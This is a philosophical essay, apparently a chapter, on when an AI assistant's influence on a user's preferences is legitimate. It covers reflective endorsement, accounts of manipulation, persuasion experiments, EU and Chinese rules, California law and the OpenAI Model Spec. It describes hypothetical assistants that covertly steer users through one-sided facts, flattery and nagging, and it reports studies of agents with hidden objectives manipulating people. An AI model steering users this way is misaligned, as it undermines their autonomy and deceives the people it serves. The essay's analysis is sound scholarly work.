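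Christman's requirement that a person reflect in a variety of conditions is a better test of whether the assistant is still producing the person's approval. Dana could go a month without the assistant, talk to her old drama teacher and read the best written case for acting. Her approval of the change is suspect if she gives it only while the assistant is explaining the change to her. If she approves in all these settings, the charge that the assistant is still producing her approval becomes much weaker. It doesn't disappear, because a deep enough change would survive all these conditions, and Alice's contentment might survive them too.

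Defenders can also ask whether people endorse the way they reflect. Anthropic, for instance, wants AIs to help people "to reflect in ways they would endorse". But the assistant could have influenced that endorsement too, and asking whether people endorse it in turn raises the same problem. To avoid repeating this question indefinitely, defenders have to rule out some influences on reflection, such as deception, without waiting for the user to reject them. They are then relying on a process standard, which is a real concession. It is a limited one because the standard only protects the conditions under which Dana judges, and she still makes the judgement.

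### Answers that nobody has given

Nobody can observe what Dana would have said under conditions that never occurred. Researchers can inform some users and ask them again, which brings them closer to those conditions, but for most changes the developer or the assistant has to predict the answer. A company that profits when people keep using its product has a reason to predict that they would approve of the changes.

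There may also be no answer to predict. Lang uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which the options are on a par and a person makes one of them worth choosing by committing herself to it. Dana's choice between acting and accountancy could easily be like this. If it is, more information won't reveal what she would endorse, because she has yet to settle it. Lang quotes Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised language model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide".

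Lang replies that the adviser should reason with the user but leave the decision to her, which he calls co-reasoning. When she says her values have changed, the adviser asks what changed, and if it doubts her, it has to explain why. It asks for more explanation if the change is abrupt, large and poorly motivated than if it is small and easy to understand. It can't veto what she does, but it can wait to revise its picture of her values until the conversation gives it reason to. In May, such an adviser might have reminded Dana that in January she expected to regret not trying, and asked what had changed since.

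Dana's actual answer in May would be better evidence than a guess at what she would say, and she would have noticed the change while she could still resist it. But co-reasoning is so far only a proposal, and Lang reports no trial of it. Forty rounds of friendly questioning could wear a person down just as forty reminders about rent could. Co-reasoning also suits choices about careers better than choices about dinner, since few people want to defend a change in what they like to eat. For small and reversible changes, a rough guess at what the user would endorse is probably good enough, as it is when people choose presents for each other.

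### Values a person is still learning

A person needs some grasp of a value to endorse it on reflection, and someone just starting to acquire it doesn't yet have much. Agnes Callard studies such people in *Aspiration* (2018), which Lang draws on. A student might take a music class because she hopes to love music that now bores her. Her reason for listening has a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now", in Callard's words, and another side that she will fully understand only once she has become the person she hopes to be. Callard calls such reasons proleptic.

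Dana's reasons for acting may be like this. In April she can say only something vague about how it feels to be on stage, but she can easily name the salary as a reason to choose the firm. If the assistant judges each of her wants by whether she can now give good reasons for it, it will tend to favour the safe career, even if the assistant itself has no bias towards safety.

L. A. Paul makes the problem harder in *Transformative Experience* (2014) by pointing out that some experiences teach people what they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a child. If five years as an actor would be like this for Dana, she can't be fully informed about that life without living it, and by then she would be judging with different priorities. So there might be no single thing she would endorse if she knew everything.

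Careful reflection can also lead people to endorse the wrong thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and protects him by lying to men looking for runaway slaves, while believing he ought to give Jim up. Lang mentions this as a possible case of someone acting well on a value he doesn't yet endorse or fully understand. An assistant that followed Huck's considered judgement then would have told him to turn Jim in.

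An adviser faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold Dana to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and accept whatever she now says she values. Suppose she says in May that she no longer wants to act. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may still want to act but be talking herself out of it because auditions are exhausting. Lang suggests that feeling she had betrayed herself would point to exhaustion, while feeling that the old ambition belonged to someone else would point to a real change. He treats these clues as fallible. They are weaker still if the assistant has spent months making her ambition look foolish, since the assistant may have caused her to feel distant from it.

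The best reply is that a person can endorse trying out a value before she can endorse the value itself. In January Dana could say that she wanted to find out whether an actor's life suited her. Paul similarly suggests choosing such an experience according to whether one wants to discover what it is like and who one will become. On this view, an assistant should help a person with the attempt, ask her again as she learns more, and avoid making it hard for her to turn back. Dana's assistant did badly by this measure because it talked her out of the experiment before she had learned much from it.

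A developer could abuse this reply by describing every change in its users as growth. It might say that Alice was on her way to a life without guilt and couldn't see it yet. Callard's account gives grounds for rejecting that defence. A mentor can encourage an aspirant, but acquiring the value is "not work someone can do for or to you". Alice was trying to eat better, and Dana was trying to become an actor. Neither was working towards the preference her assistant gave her. People do come to love things they never set out to love, such as a city where an employer sent them, so Dana may still endorse her new career. But she can only do so once she knows all the facts, and the developer can't do it for her by saying that she was growing.

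## The case for judging how the influence works

Suppose Dana could end up at the accountancy firm in three ways. In the first, the assistant tells her in January that it thinks she should accept the offer, gives her accurate figures on actors' incomes and the best reasons for trying the stage anyway, and she changes her mind. In the second, it praises her head for numbers so lavishly that she laughs, and she takes the job partly because she enjoys the praise. In the third, it sends her the forty reminders about rent, all of them true. The job and her later gratitude are the same each time. People who judge by process say the influence was acceptable in some of these cases and not in others, regardless of the job.

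Judging how the influence works requires no opinion about whether Dana should act or keep accounts. Voters judge elections in a similar way when they accept a winner they dislike after an honest count and reject one they like after somebody stuffs the ballot boxes. This approach appeals to a company whose assistant talks to millions of people with different ideas of a good life, because the company can rule out deceiving them without deciding how they should live.

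Under a process standard, the verdict also doesn't depend on Dana's later feelings, because her gratitude a year into the job doesn't alter what the assistant wrote in April. An auditor could judge those messages before she signed a contract, without guessing what she would endorse under ideal conditions. The standard also explains why people who benefit from an assistant's influence can still feel wronged. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests, but argue that its deeper harm is the challenge to personal autonomy.

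All of this depends on being able to tell an acceptable process from an unacceptable one, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

### Accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". It typically works by exploiting a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Because it is hidden, it differs from rational persuasion, and also from coercion, whose victims know what is happening to them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even though nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

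The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys the alternatives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). His main objection to the hidden-influence view is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though both are hard to miss. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as trickery. In Noggle's own version from 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. These include that a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what matters most for the choice.

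Others treat manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. In their example, a doctor lets a patient see that he will be upset if she refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. This definition doesn't cover lying, though, and defining manipulation as trickery doesn't seem to cover the doctor. Noggle recently proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, since someone who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgement.

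These accounts were written to describe human manipulators, who usually want something. A program that tries out notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back might settle on tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Michael Klenk's account, which Noggle also discusses, handles this case more easily. Klenk considers a manipulator negligent, in that he influences someone without caring whether his method shows her a reason to do what he wants. A system can fit that description without any plan to mislead.

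Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, build their account around AI from the start and use four criteria.

- **Incentive.** The system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would earn it more reward in training. In Dana's case, there would be an incentive if the assistant's replies changed her preference and the new preference led her to rate it more highly.
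- **Intent.** The system acts as though it were planning for the effect. If Dana inherited a flat and the assistant switched from rent to the loneliness of touring, that would suggest it was steering her towards the firm. If it simply dropped the subject, it had probably been responding to her circumstances.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- **Harm.** On one definition, she would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

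They offer these as ingredients for a definition and find problems with each. For example, people sometimes ask for intentional influence, as when a student uses a program that orders maths exercises to change what she understands. Calling an influence harmful also requires judging which changes in a person are good, so the harm criterion belongs to a substantive standard.

Nora Ammann is concerned more with changes in values than with single decisions. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. She provisionally judges a change's legitimacy by how far the person determined it herself, but admits that this doesn't settle every case. For instance, Alice freely asked the assistant to refuse her future orders,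 and it's unclear whether holding her to that request respects her self-determination or restricts it.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann says that AI systems also must not prevent legitimate changes in values, a duty that accounts of manipulation leave out. An assistant that refused for ten years to order Alice a burger because of one request would not be manipulating anyone, but it might be holding her to a value that she had thoughtfully given up.

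### Three routes to the same job

The accounts give these verdicts on Dana's three routes to the firm:

| Account | Sound argument | Open flattery | True but one-sided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Acceptable | Acceptable if she sees that the praise is meant to move her | Manipulative, because she sees each reminder but not the pattern |
| Trickery | Acceptable | Manipulative if she comes to believe exaggerated praise | Manipulative, because rent takes up more of her attention than it deserves |
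| Pressure | Acceptable | Acceptable unless she feels she has to please the assistant | Manipulative only if the reminders amount to nagging |
| Negligence (Klenk) | Acceptable | Manipulative, because the assistant doesn't care whether the praise gives her a reason | Manipulative if it picks facts for their effect on her |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm (Carroll, Chan and colleagues) | Acceptable, because she knows about the influence and assents to it | Possibly a strong incentive, but little covertness | Covert, and intentional if the assistant changes its facts to keep steering her |
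| Self-determined change (Ammann) | Acceptable | Depends on whether she can recognise and resist its effect | Doubtful, because she can't resist a change she hasn't noticed |

They agree about the sound argument and nearly agree about the one-sided facts, but they disagree about flattery. A defender of the hidden-influence view can say that if Dana knows the assistant is flattering her and gives in, she has acted on a bad reason, but the decision was still hers. This seems right for one compliment but is less convincing after six months of them, because Dana can notice every compliment and still not notice that she has started to avoid topics that earn her none.

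Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a person who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. By that definition, Dana is coerced if she rolls her eyes at the praise and it works anyway, which is odd because she could still turn the job down. Klenk's account explains the problem better. The praise doesn't show that Dana would like accountancy, and the assistant would have used it whether or not she would.

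The one-sided facts are harder to catch because a fact-checker would pass every message. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real crashes. But every answer leaves something out, and Noggle points out that even nutrition labels may steer people towards choosing food for health over taste. A barrister is one-sided and the jury knows it, so one-sidedness can't be wrong in itself. Dana's assistant would have been much easier to defend if it had told her in January that it was going to argue for the firm and that she could ask for the other side at any time. It acted wrongly by selecting facts to support a conclusion while appearing to help her plan an acting career.

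### Persuasion by volume

Experiments on persuasive AI suggest that the stream of facts is the most important of the three cases. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Further training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changes to the models' instructions by as much as 27%. Both methods had larger effects than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model. They worked by getting the models to find and use more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

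In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points more than a chat about an unpolitical topic did, and the AI moved participants 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after two long sessions of coaching against the AI, they still moved participants 4.1 points less than it did.

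The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human speed, sending messages of about 50 words a minute and a half apart. Without those limits, it wrote 294-word messages almost instantly. In a typical conversation, it produced roughly 1,900 words and 37 checkable claims, compared with 12 claims for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Participants also had little sense of which claims were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

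This resembles the sound argument in that the AI states its claims openly and anyone can dispute them, but nobody can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Whether the method is acceptable depends on why more claims persuade people more, which Hackenburg and colleagues say their data don't settle. A long list might make a person more likely to meet the one argument that matters to her. She would then be responding to a reason, and a process standard should accept the change. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, so that many weak points would persuade them as well as a few good ones.

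A follow-up five to ten months later offers a little evidence that the AI doesn't simply overwhelm people. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had mainly overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did.

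The verdict is clearer when the claims are false. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, training a model only to persuade doesn't favor the true ones. Training a model this way is very close to what Klenk means by negligence. Inaccuracy isn't inevitable, since some of the models in the 2026 study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the AI. Dense information therefore seems acceptable when the developer has made sure it is accurate, the assistant is open about which side it is arguing for, and the user can stop and ask about any of it.

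These experiments mostly measured opinions about public policy, which depend more on factual beliefs than Dana's wish to act does. One did measure a choice, by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after they talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either. The AI changed what people did that day, but there is no sign that it gave them a lasting preference for donating.

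### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act turns part of this debate into law. Its prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers a case only if all of the following are true.

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
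3. The aim or the effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm requirement makes this much narrower than a pure process standard. Forty reminders about rent may well have impaired Dana's ability to make an informed decision, but a respectable job with colleagues she likes is hardly a significant harm, so her assistant probably did nothing illegal. Alice's assistant comes closer to breaking the law because she already had health problems. A chatbot that moved voters a few points with false claims might impair their decisions too, but a regulator would struggle to show that significant harm followed.

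The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply to a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was adopted, proposes identifying manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. Intent here means a systematic pattern rather than an accident. The paper treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. The final law covers techniques that distort behaviour even if nobody intended them to, which helps in dealing with systems that learn to manipulate during training.

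The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. An assistant that announced it would argue for the firm would fare much better under that test than Dana's. Since August 2025, companies that break the prohibition have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

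### Upbringing and advertising

Critics say process standards strict enough to condemn Dana's assistant would also condemn nearly everything that made her who she is. Her parents took her to plays when she was five, praised her for performing and never mentioned that actors struggle to pay rent. She couldn't have weighed the reasons or seen the pattern. Perfume advertisements give people no reasons, yet the AI Act's preamble says ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

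One reply is that even if influence is unavoidable, not every use of it is acceptable. Noggle imagines a man on an underground train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an assistant can't avoid mentioning some facts before others, but that doesn't entitle it to choose the order that wears Dana down.

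Children are a special case because they don't yet have the judgement that a process standard protects. Good parents influence a child in ways she can't assess, but they also teach her to argue back, and by 25 she can reject the tastes they gave her, such as a love of the theatre. An upbringing designed to stop her from ever questioning it would fail the standard, and most people would agree that it should.

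Advertising is a better objection. Some defenders accept that much of it is manipulative, and others doubt that it has much power over people. But advertisers also have a different relationship with people than assistants do. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary. People know that a perfume company wants to sell perfume, so they discount what it tells them. Dana asked her assistant to help her plan, so she had no reason to discount its reminders in the same way. This difference justifies holding assistants to a stricter standard than billboards, and it makes an assistant that carries hidden advertising worse than a billboard or an ordinary assistant.

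### Harmful preferences from a clean process

The other objection is that people can come to want terrible things without anyone manipulating them. Suppose a father of two asks an assistant about climbing cliffs without ropes. The assistant accurately explains how people die doing it, gives the case against it and answers his questions. By the end of the summer, he loves climbing this way more than anything else. Defenders of process can reply that the assistant respected him and that the risk is his to take. They can add that his children may have a complaint against him for climbing, but that this doesn't show anything wrong with how he came to want to climb.

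That reply is harder to accept when the assistant itself is the attraction. An assistant might never lie or flatter, tell its user plainly that it is a program, and encourage her to see her friends, yet be so interesting that over two years she loses her taste for human company. An auditor could read every message and find nothing to object to. If something has gone wrong, it is in what she now wants or in how her life is going, and a process standard covers neither.

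A bad process can also have a good result. Noggle describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Many people would think the friend was justified, though it would have been better to find an honest way of helping her. An assistant could face the same choice, with only a few messages in which to change her mind. People who judge influence by its process can allow for this by treating manipulation as a serious wrong that other considerations sometimes outweigh. But to decide whether they outweigh it here, someone has to judge how bad it would be for her to go back, and they can't work that out from an account of manipulation.

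## The case for standards that do not depend on the user's approval

An honest assistant that never flatters can still cause its user to lose her taste for human company. Suppose this happens to Ruth. She moves to a new town after her husband dies, knows nobody there and spends most evenings talking to the assistant, which often suggests that she join a choir. Two years later she says that human company is more trouble than it's worth and that she is happier than she has been in a long time. She says the same after a month without the assistant and after reading every message it sent her. So her satisfaction, her considered approval and the assistant's conduct all count in favour of the change.

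Some people would still worry about Ruth because they think a preference shift can be bad even when the person welcomes it. They may believe she has merely adapted to loneliness, or that a good life involves more than getting what one wants. In other cases, they may think the assistant owed something to people besides its user.

### Adapting to what is available

The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preference formation" for what happens when a person stops wanting something because she can't have it, without noticing that this is why. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country will probably go on preferring it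 whichever is easier to reach. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option becomes available again. Ruth's preference would look adaptive if she wanted company again as soon as a friendly neighbour moved in.

Elster's account depends on how a preference arose, so it is still close to a process standard. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that this isn't enough, because adjusting to limits is often healthy. Children who want to fly like birds, for example, give up the idea without being harmed. For Nussbaum, it matters what the person has stopped wanting. She described women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who had too little food and no clean water, but didn't think of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme reached them. She proposed ten central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or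 be, including bodily health, attachment to other people, practical reason and play. By her standard, an assistant does harm if it reconciles someone to lacking one of these.

Serene Khader worried that outsiders would then see adaptation everywhere. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she pointed out that a woman who accepts unfair treatment may know exactly what she is losing and still be choosing the best option available. Khader therefore set three criteria for calling a preference inappropriately adaptive. It must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person must have formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we must expect it to change in better conditions. Even when a preference meets all three, she wanted outsiders to treat the label as a suspicion to investigate with the person concerned.

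Ruth may meet these conditions, though a life without close human company isn't obviously inconsistent with basic flourishing. Alice meets them much less clearly, because she could always have cooked or ordered a salad, and nothing suggests she turned to burgers because she lacked better options. If her change was bad for her, something else must explain why.

### Well-being beyond getting what one wants

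In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into those based on pleasure, those based on fulfilled desires and "objective list" theories, which hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. He tested the desire theories with an imaginary drug. Someone offers to addict you to it, so that you wake every morning with an intense desire for an injection, and to supply it free for life. The injections aren't pleasant, but they always satisfy the desire. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction would improve your life, but hardly anyone thinks it would.

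Desire theorists can reply that only a person's preferences about her life as a whole count, and that most people would rather not live as addicts. But an assistant can change those preferences too. Alice now wants a life in which she doesn't watch her diet. If we judge her life by her present preferences, the assistant improved it by giving her a want that was easy to satisfy.

An objective list that includes health can explain what might be wrong with that. But Peter Railton argued in *Facts and Values* (1986) that something can't be good for a person if it would not appeal to her at all, even when she was rational and informed. If no choir or friendship could ever appeal to Ruth again, it is hard to see in what sense they would be good for *her*. Defenders can partly answer him by adding enjoyment and running one's own life to the list. Judgments based on the list then won't always overrule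 the user's own. If burgers slightly raise Alice's risk of a heart attack but end years of anxiety, eating them may well be good for her by the list's standard.

### People other than the user

The father of two who took up climbing without ropes might be right that it makes his own life better. But his children could still lose their father, and he can't waive their claims for them. Gabriel and colleagues argue that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, according to principles that society reaches through fair deliberation.

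This argument requires no theory of what is good for the user. But nearly every preference affects somebody else. Alice's children would presumably like her to eat better, and if every such interest counted, her duties to third parties would extend even to what she has for dinner. It seems more reasonable to count only what people are entitled to. Children aren't entitled to have a parent eat better, though they are perhaps entitled to have her avoid taking grave risks for fun.

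### The norms of a good assistant

None of this is guidance on how an assistant should behave day to day. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant rather than to satisfy its user's preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" starts from the claim that preferences derive from values and reasons. A preference ranks one option above another without explaining why. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. Alice might first judge a burger and a salad separately for health, pleasure and cost. She then weighs these judgements against each other, as far as she can, to rank the two meals, and finally she chooses. If her ranking flips, she may have come to judge burgers healthier, or she may have started to give health less weight.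 An assistant that records only the ranking can't tell which. Sometimes she may be unable to weigh the values against each other, and then she has no preference for the assistant to satisfy.

They next argue that the usual theory of rational choice can't be used to judge which preferences are acceptable. People can use it to work out how to get what they want, but it offers almost no guidance on what to want.

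When preferences change because people learn something, an assistant could aim at what the user would want if she were better informed. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that values can also drift, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. Social norms, some of them oppressive, also shape people's preferences. So there may be no single set of preferences for the assistant to aim at.

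For narrow tasks such as buying groceries, they think preferences are usually a good enough guide, because people know how they want to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant they suggest these norms:

- It doesn't presume to know what the user wants, and is wary of carrying a preference over from one setting to another.
- When a choice is hard, it helps the user to make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best.
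- It respects the values behind her requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves. It lets those values change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people. It might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm in anger, and might refuse to harm someone directly.

Dana's assistant broke the second norm by favouring the accountancy firm. The third norm supports reminding Alice of her original request, because that request expressed a concern for her health, but it also counts against holding her to it forever.

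Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide the full list of norms collectively, but they think developers already have a way to teach them to a model. The contractors who compare replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. So although Ouyang and colleagues described their method as fitting a model to people's stated preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it teaches the model an approximate standard. Developers could collect judgements about ideal assistance in the same way, or train on written principles. An assistant would still learn each user's preferences, but would treat them as information about how to help that user.

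They also warn against letting the majority decide norms. If most people who judge replies are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, an assistant trained on their judgements will cause harm. One remedy is to give more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

The weak point is the phrase "acceptable ways" in the third norm. People disagree about whether Ruth's values changed acceptably, and the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle that. But it does let a developer ask an easier question, which is how an assistant should treat a lonely user while her preferences are changing. Suggesting a choir seems like part of a decent answer, whatever one thinks of how she ended up.

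### OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of role norms

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is a working example of such norms. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, faithfulness to human intent and human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

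Several of its rules resemble the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. She can also ask it to argue from a particular point of view, but it shouldn't adopt one just because she seems to want to hear it.

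*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users in cases they didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces her judgement with its own. The model should therefore consider how she might respond if she had relevant information or more time. For example, it can point out that she may regret sending an angry email. It mustn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. This is close to reflective endorsement, with the added rule that the user has to do the endorsing herself.

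How strongly these norms bind depends on their level in a hierarchy, which OpenAI (2025) set out in an earlier version. Nobody can override root-level rules in a conversation. Users can explicitly override user-level defaults, and context alone can override guidelines. OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid being paternalistic. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. Newsroom America reports that the additions on human agency are defaults.

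Much of the Model Spec therefore applies only until the user waives it. The root-level rules come closer to a standard that holds whether or not the user approves. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant, and Ruth could not have switched that section off. OpenAI also commits, as a red line, not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Teenagers get additional protection, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified which kinds of relational interaction with them are appropriate.

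Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Alice's case would be difficult because the principle doesn't define how many reminders are too many. Reminding her once of her original request helps her reflect, but reminding her at every dinner is nagging. Infobae reports that OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

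### Laws on companion chatbots

A company can rewrite its own norms whenever it likes. Two governments have made some norms binding on chatbots that people use for company.

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, among others, but the definition is broad enough that some general assistants may fall under it. Operators have these duties:

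- If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users that it is artificial.
- The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and may not offer the chatbot without one. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours of continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
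- The operator must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
- From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals it made.

People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that requirement. As a result, SB 243 barely applies to Ruth's case. It allows a companion to occupy every evening of an adult's life as long as the companion is open about being a machine and its operator has a plan for a crisis.

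China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025 that went much further than California's law. The provisions below are the draft's, and the final text may differ:

- Providers may not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.
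- They must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction.
- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They must remind them by pop-up or similar means at first use, at each new login and when they show signs of over-dependence.
- After two hours of continuous use, they must prompt the user to pause.
- They must offer an easy way out of an emotional companionship service and may not obstruct a user who wants to leave.
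- If a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, a human must take over the conversation and the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Minors need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and providers may not simulate the relatives of elderly users.

The rule about leaving would probably cover the farewell hooks that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, even if users don't mind them. The rule about dependence would apply to Ruth, who might have to put up with interventions she finds insulting. It would also require the provider to monitor her moods, and she might reasonably object to that more than to the companion.

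### The charge of paternalism

The case against applying such a standard to Ruth is that it would be paternalistic. On the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition, paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good and without her consent.

1. Ruth is a competent adult who knows how the assistant influenced her and approves.
2. A standard that condemns the change limits what she can get from an assistant, without her consent.
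3. It does so for her own good, since nobody else has a claim against her.
4. Competent adults are entitled to decide matters that chiefly concern themselves, even if they decide badly.
5. Overriding this entitlement requires a justification that she could reasonably accept.
6. Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, so an account of the good that she rejects can't provide that justification.

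Applying the standard therefore wrongs Ruth even if the standard is right about her life. The sixth premise comes from John Rawls, who argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that thoughtful people in a free society will keep disagreeing about such matters because the questions are hard, not only because some people are biased or ignorant. Some religious traditions admire hermits, for example. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, likewise treats values as something for each person to discover.

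The second premise looks the weakest. The standard restricts the assistant, and Ruth can still avoid people if she likes. Dworkin called this "impure" paternalism, as when a government bans the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers. It is still paternalism if she wants what the rule forbids, but it leaves her more freedom than a rule about her own conduct would. The rule also needs much less justification if it guides the assistant in Ruth's first week, when it overrides nothing she wants yet, than if it takes away a companion she has come to love.

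#### Thin standards

Defenders can also propose a thin standard, which covers only what people need for almost any kind of life, such as their health, their safety and the ability to change course. Nussbaum limits hers further by protecting capabilities and letting people decide whether to use them. Someone who is fasting, for example, still has the capability to eat, which a starving person lacks. By this standard, it would be fine for Ruth to prefer the assistant's conversation as long as she could still make friends if she wanted to. The assistant would violate the standard if it had encouraged her to cut off everyone she knew.

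This meets much of the sixth premise, since both hermits and socialites have reason to want the option of company. But a thin standard doesn't cover most of what assistants do. It gives no grounds for objecting to Dana's becoming an accountant, or to Alice's burgers until they seriously damage her health.

#### Role norms that people can justify to each other

A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold is following a norm of her profession, not telling the patient how to live. The patient can see why doctors have that norm even while he is annoyed with her. Role norms for assistants could work the same way. Ruth may think she doesn't need an assistant that mentions choirs, yet accept that an assistant with millions of users can't always tell who is content and who is lonely.

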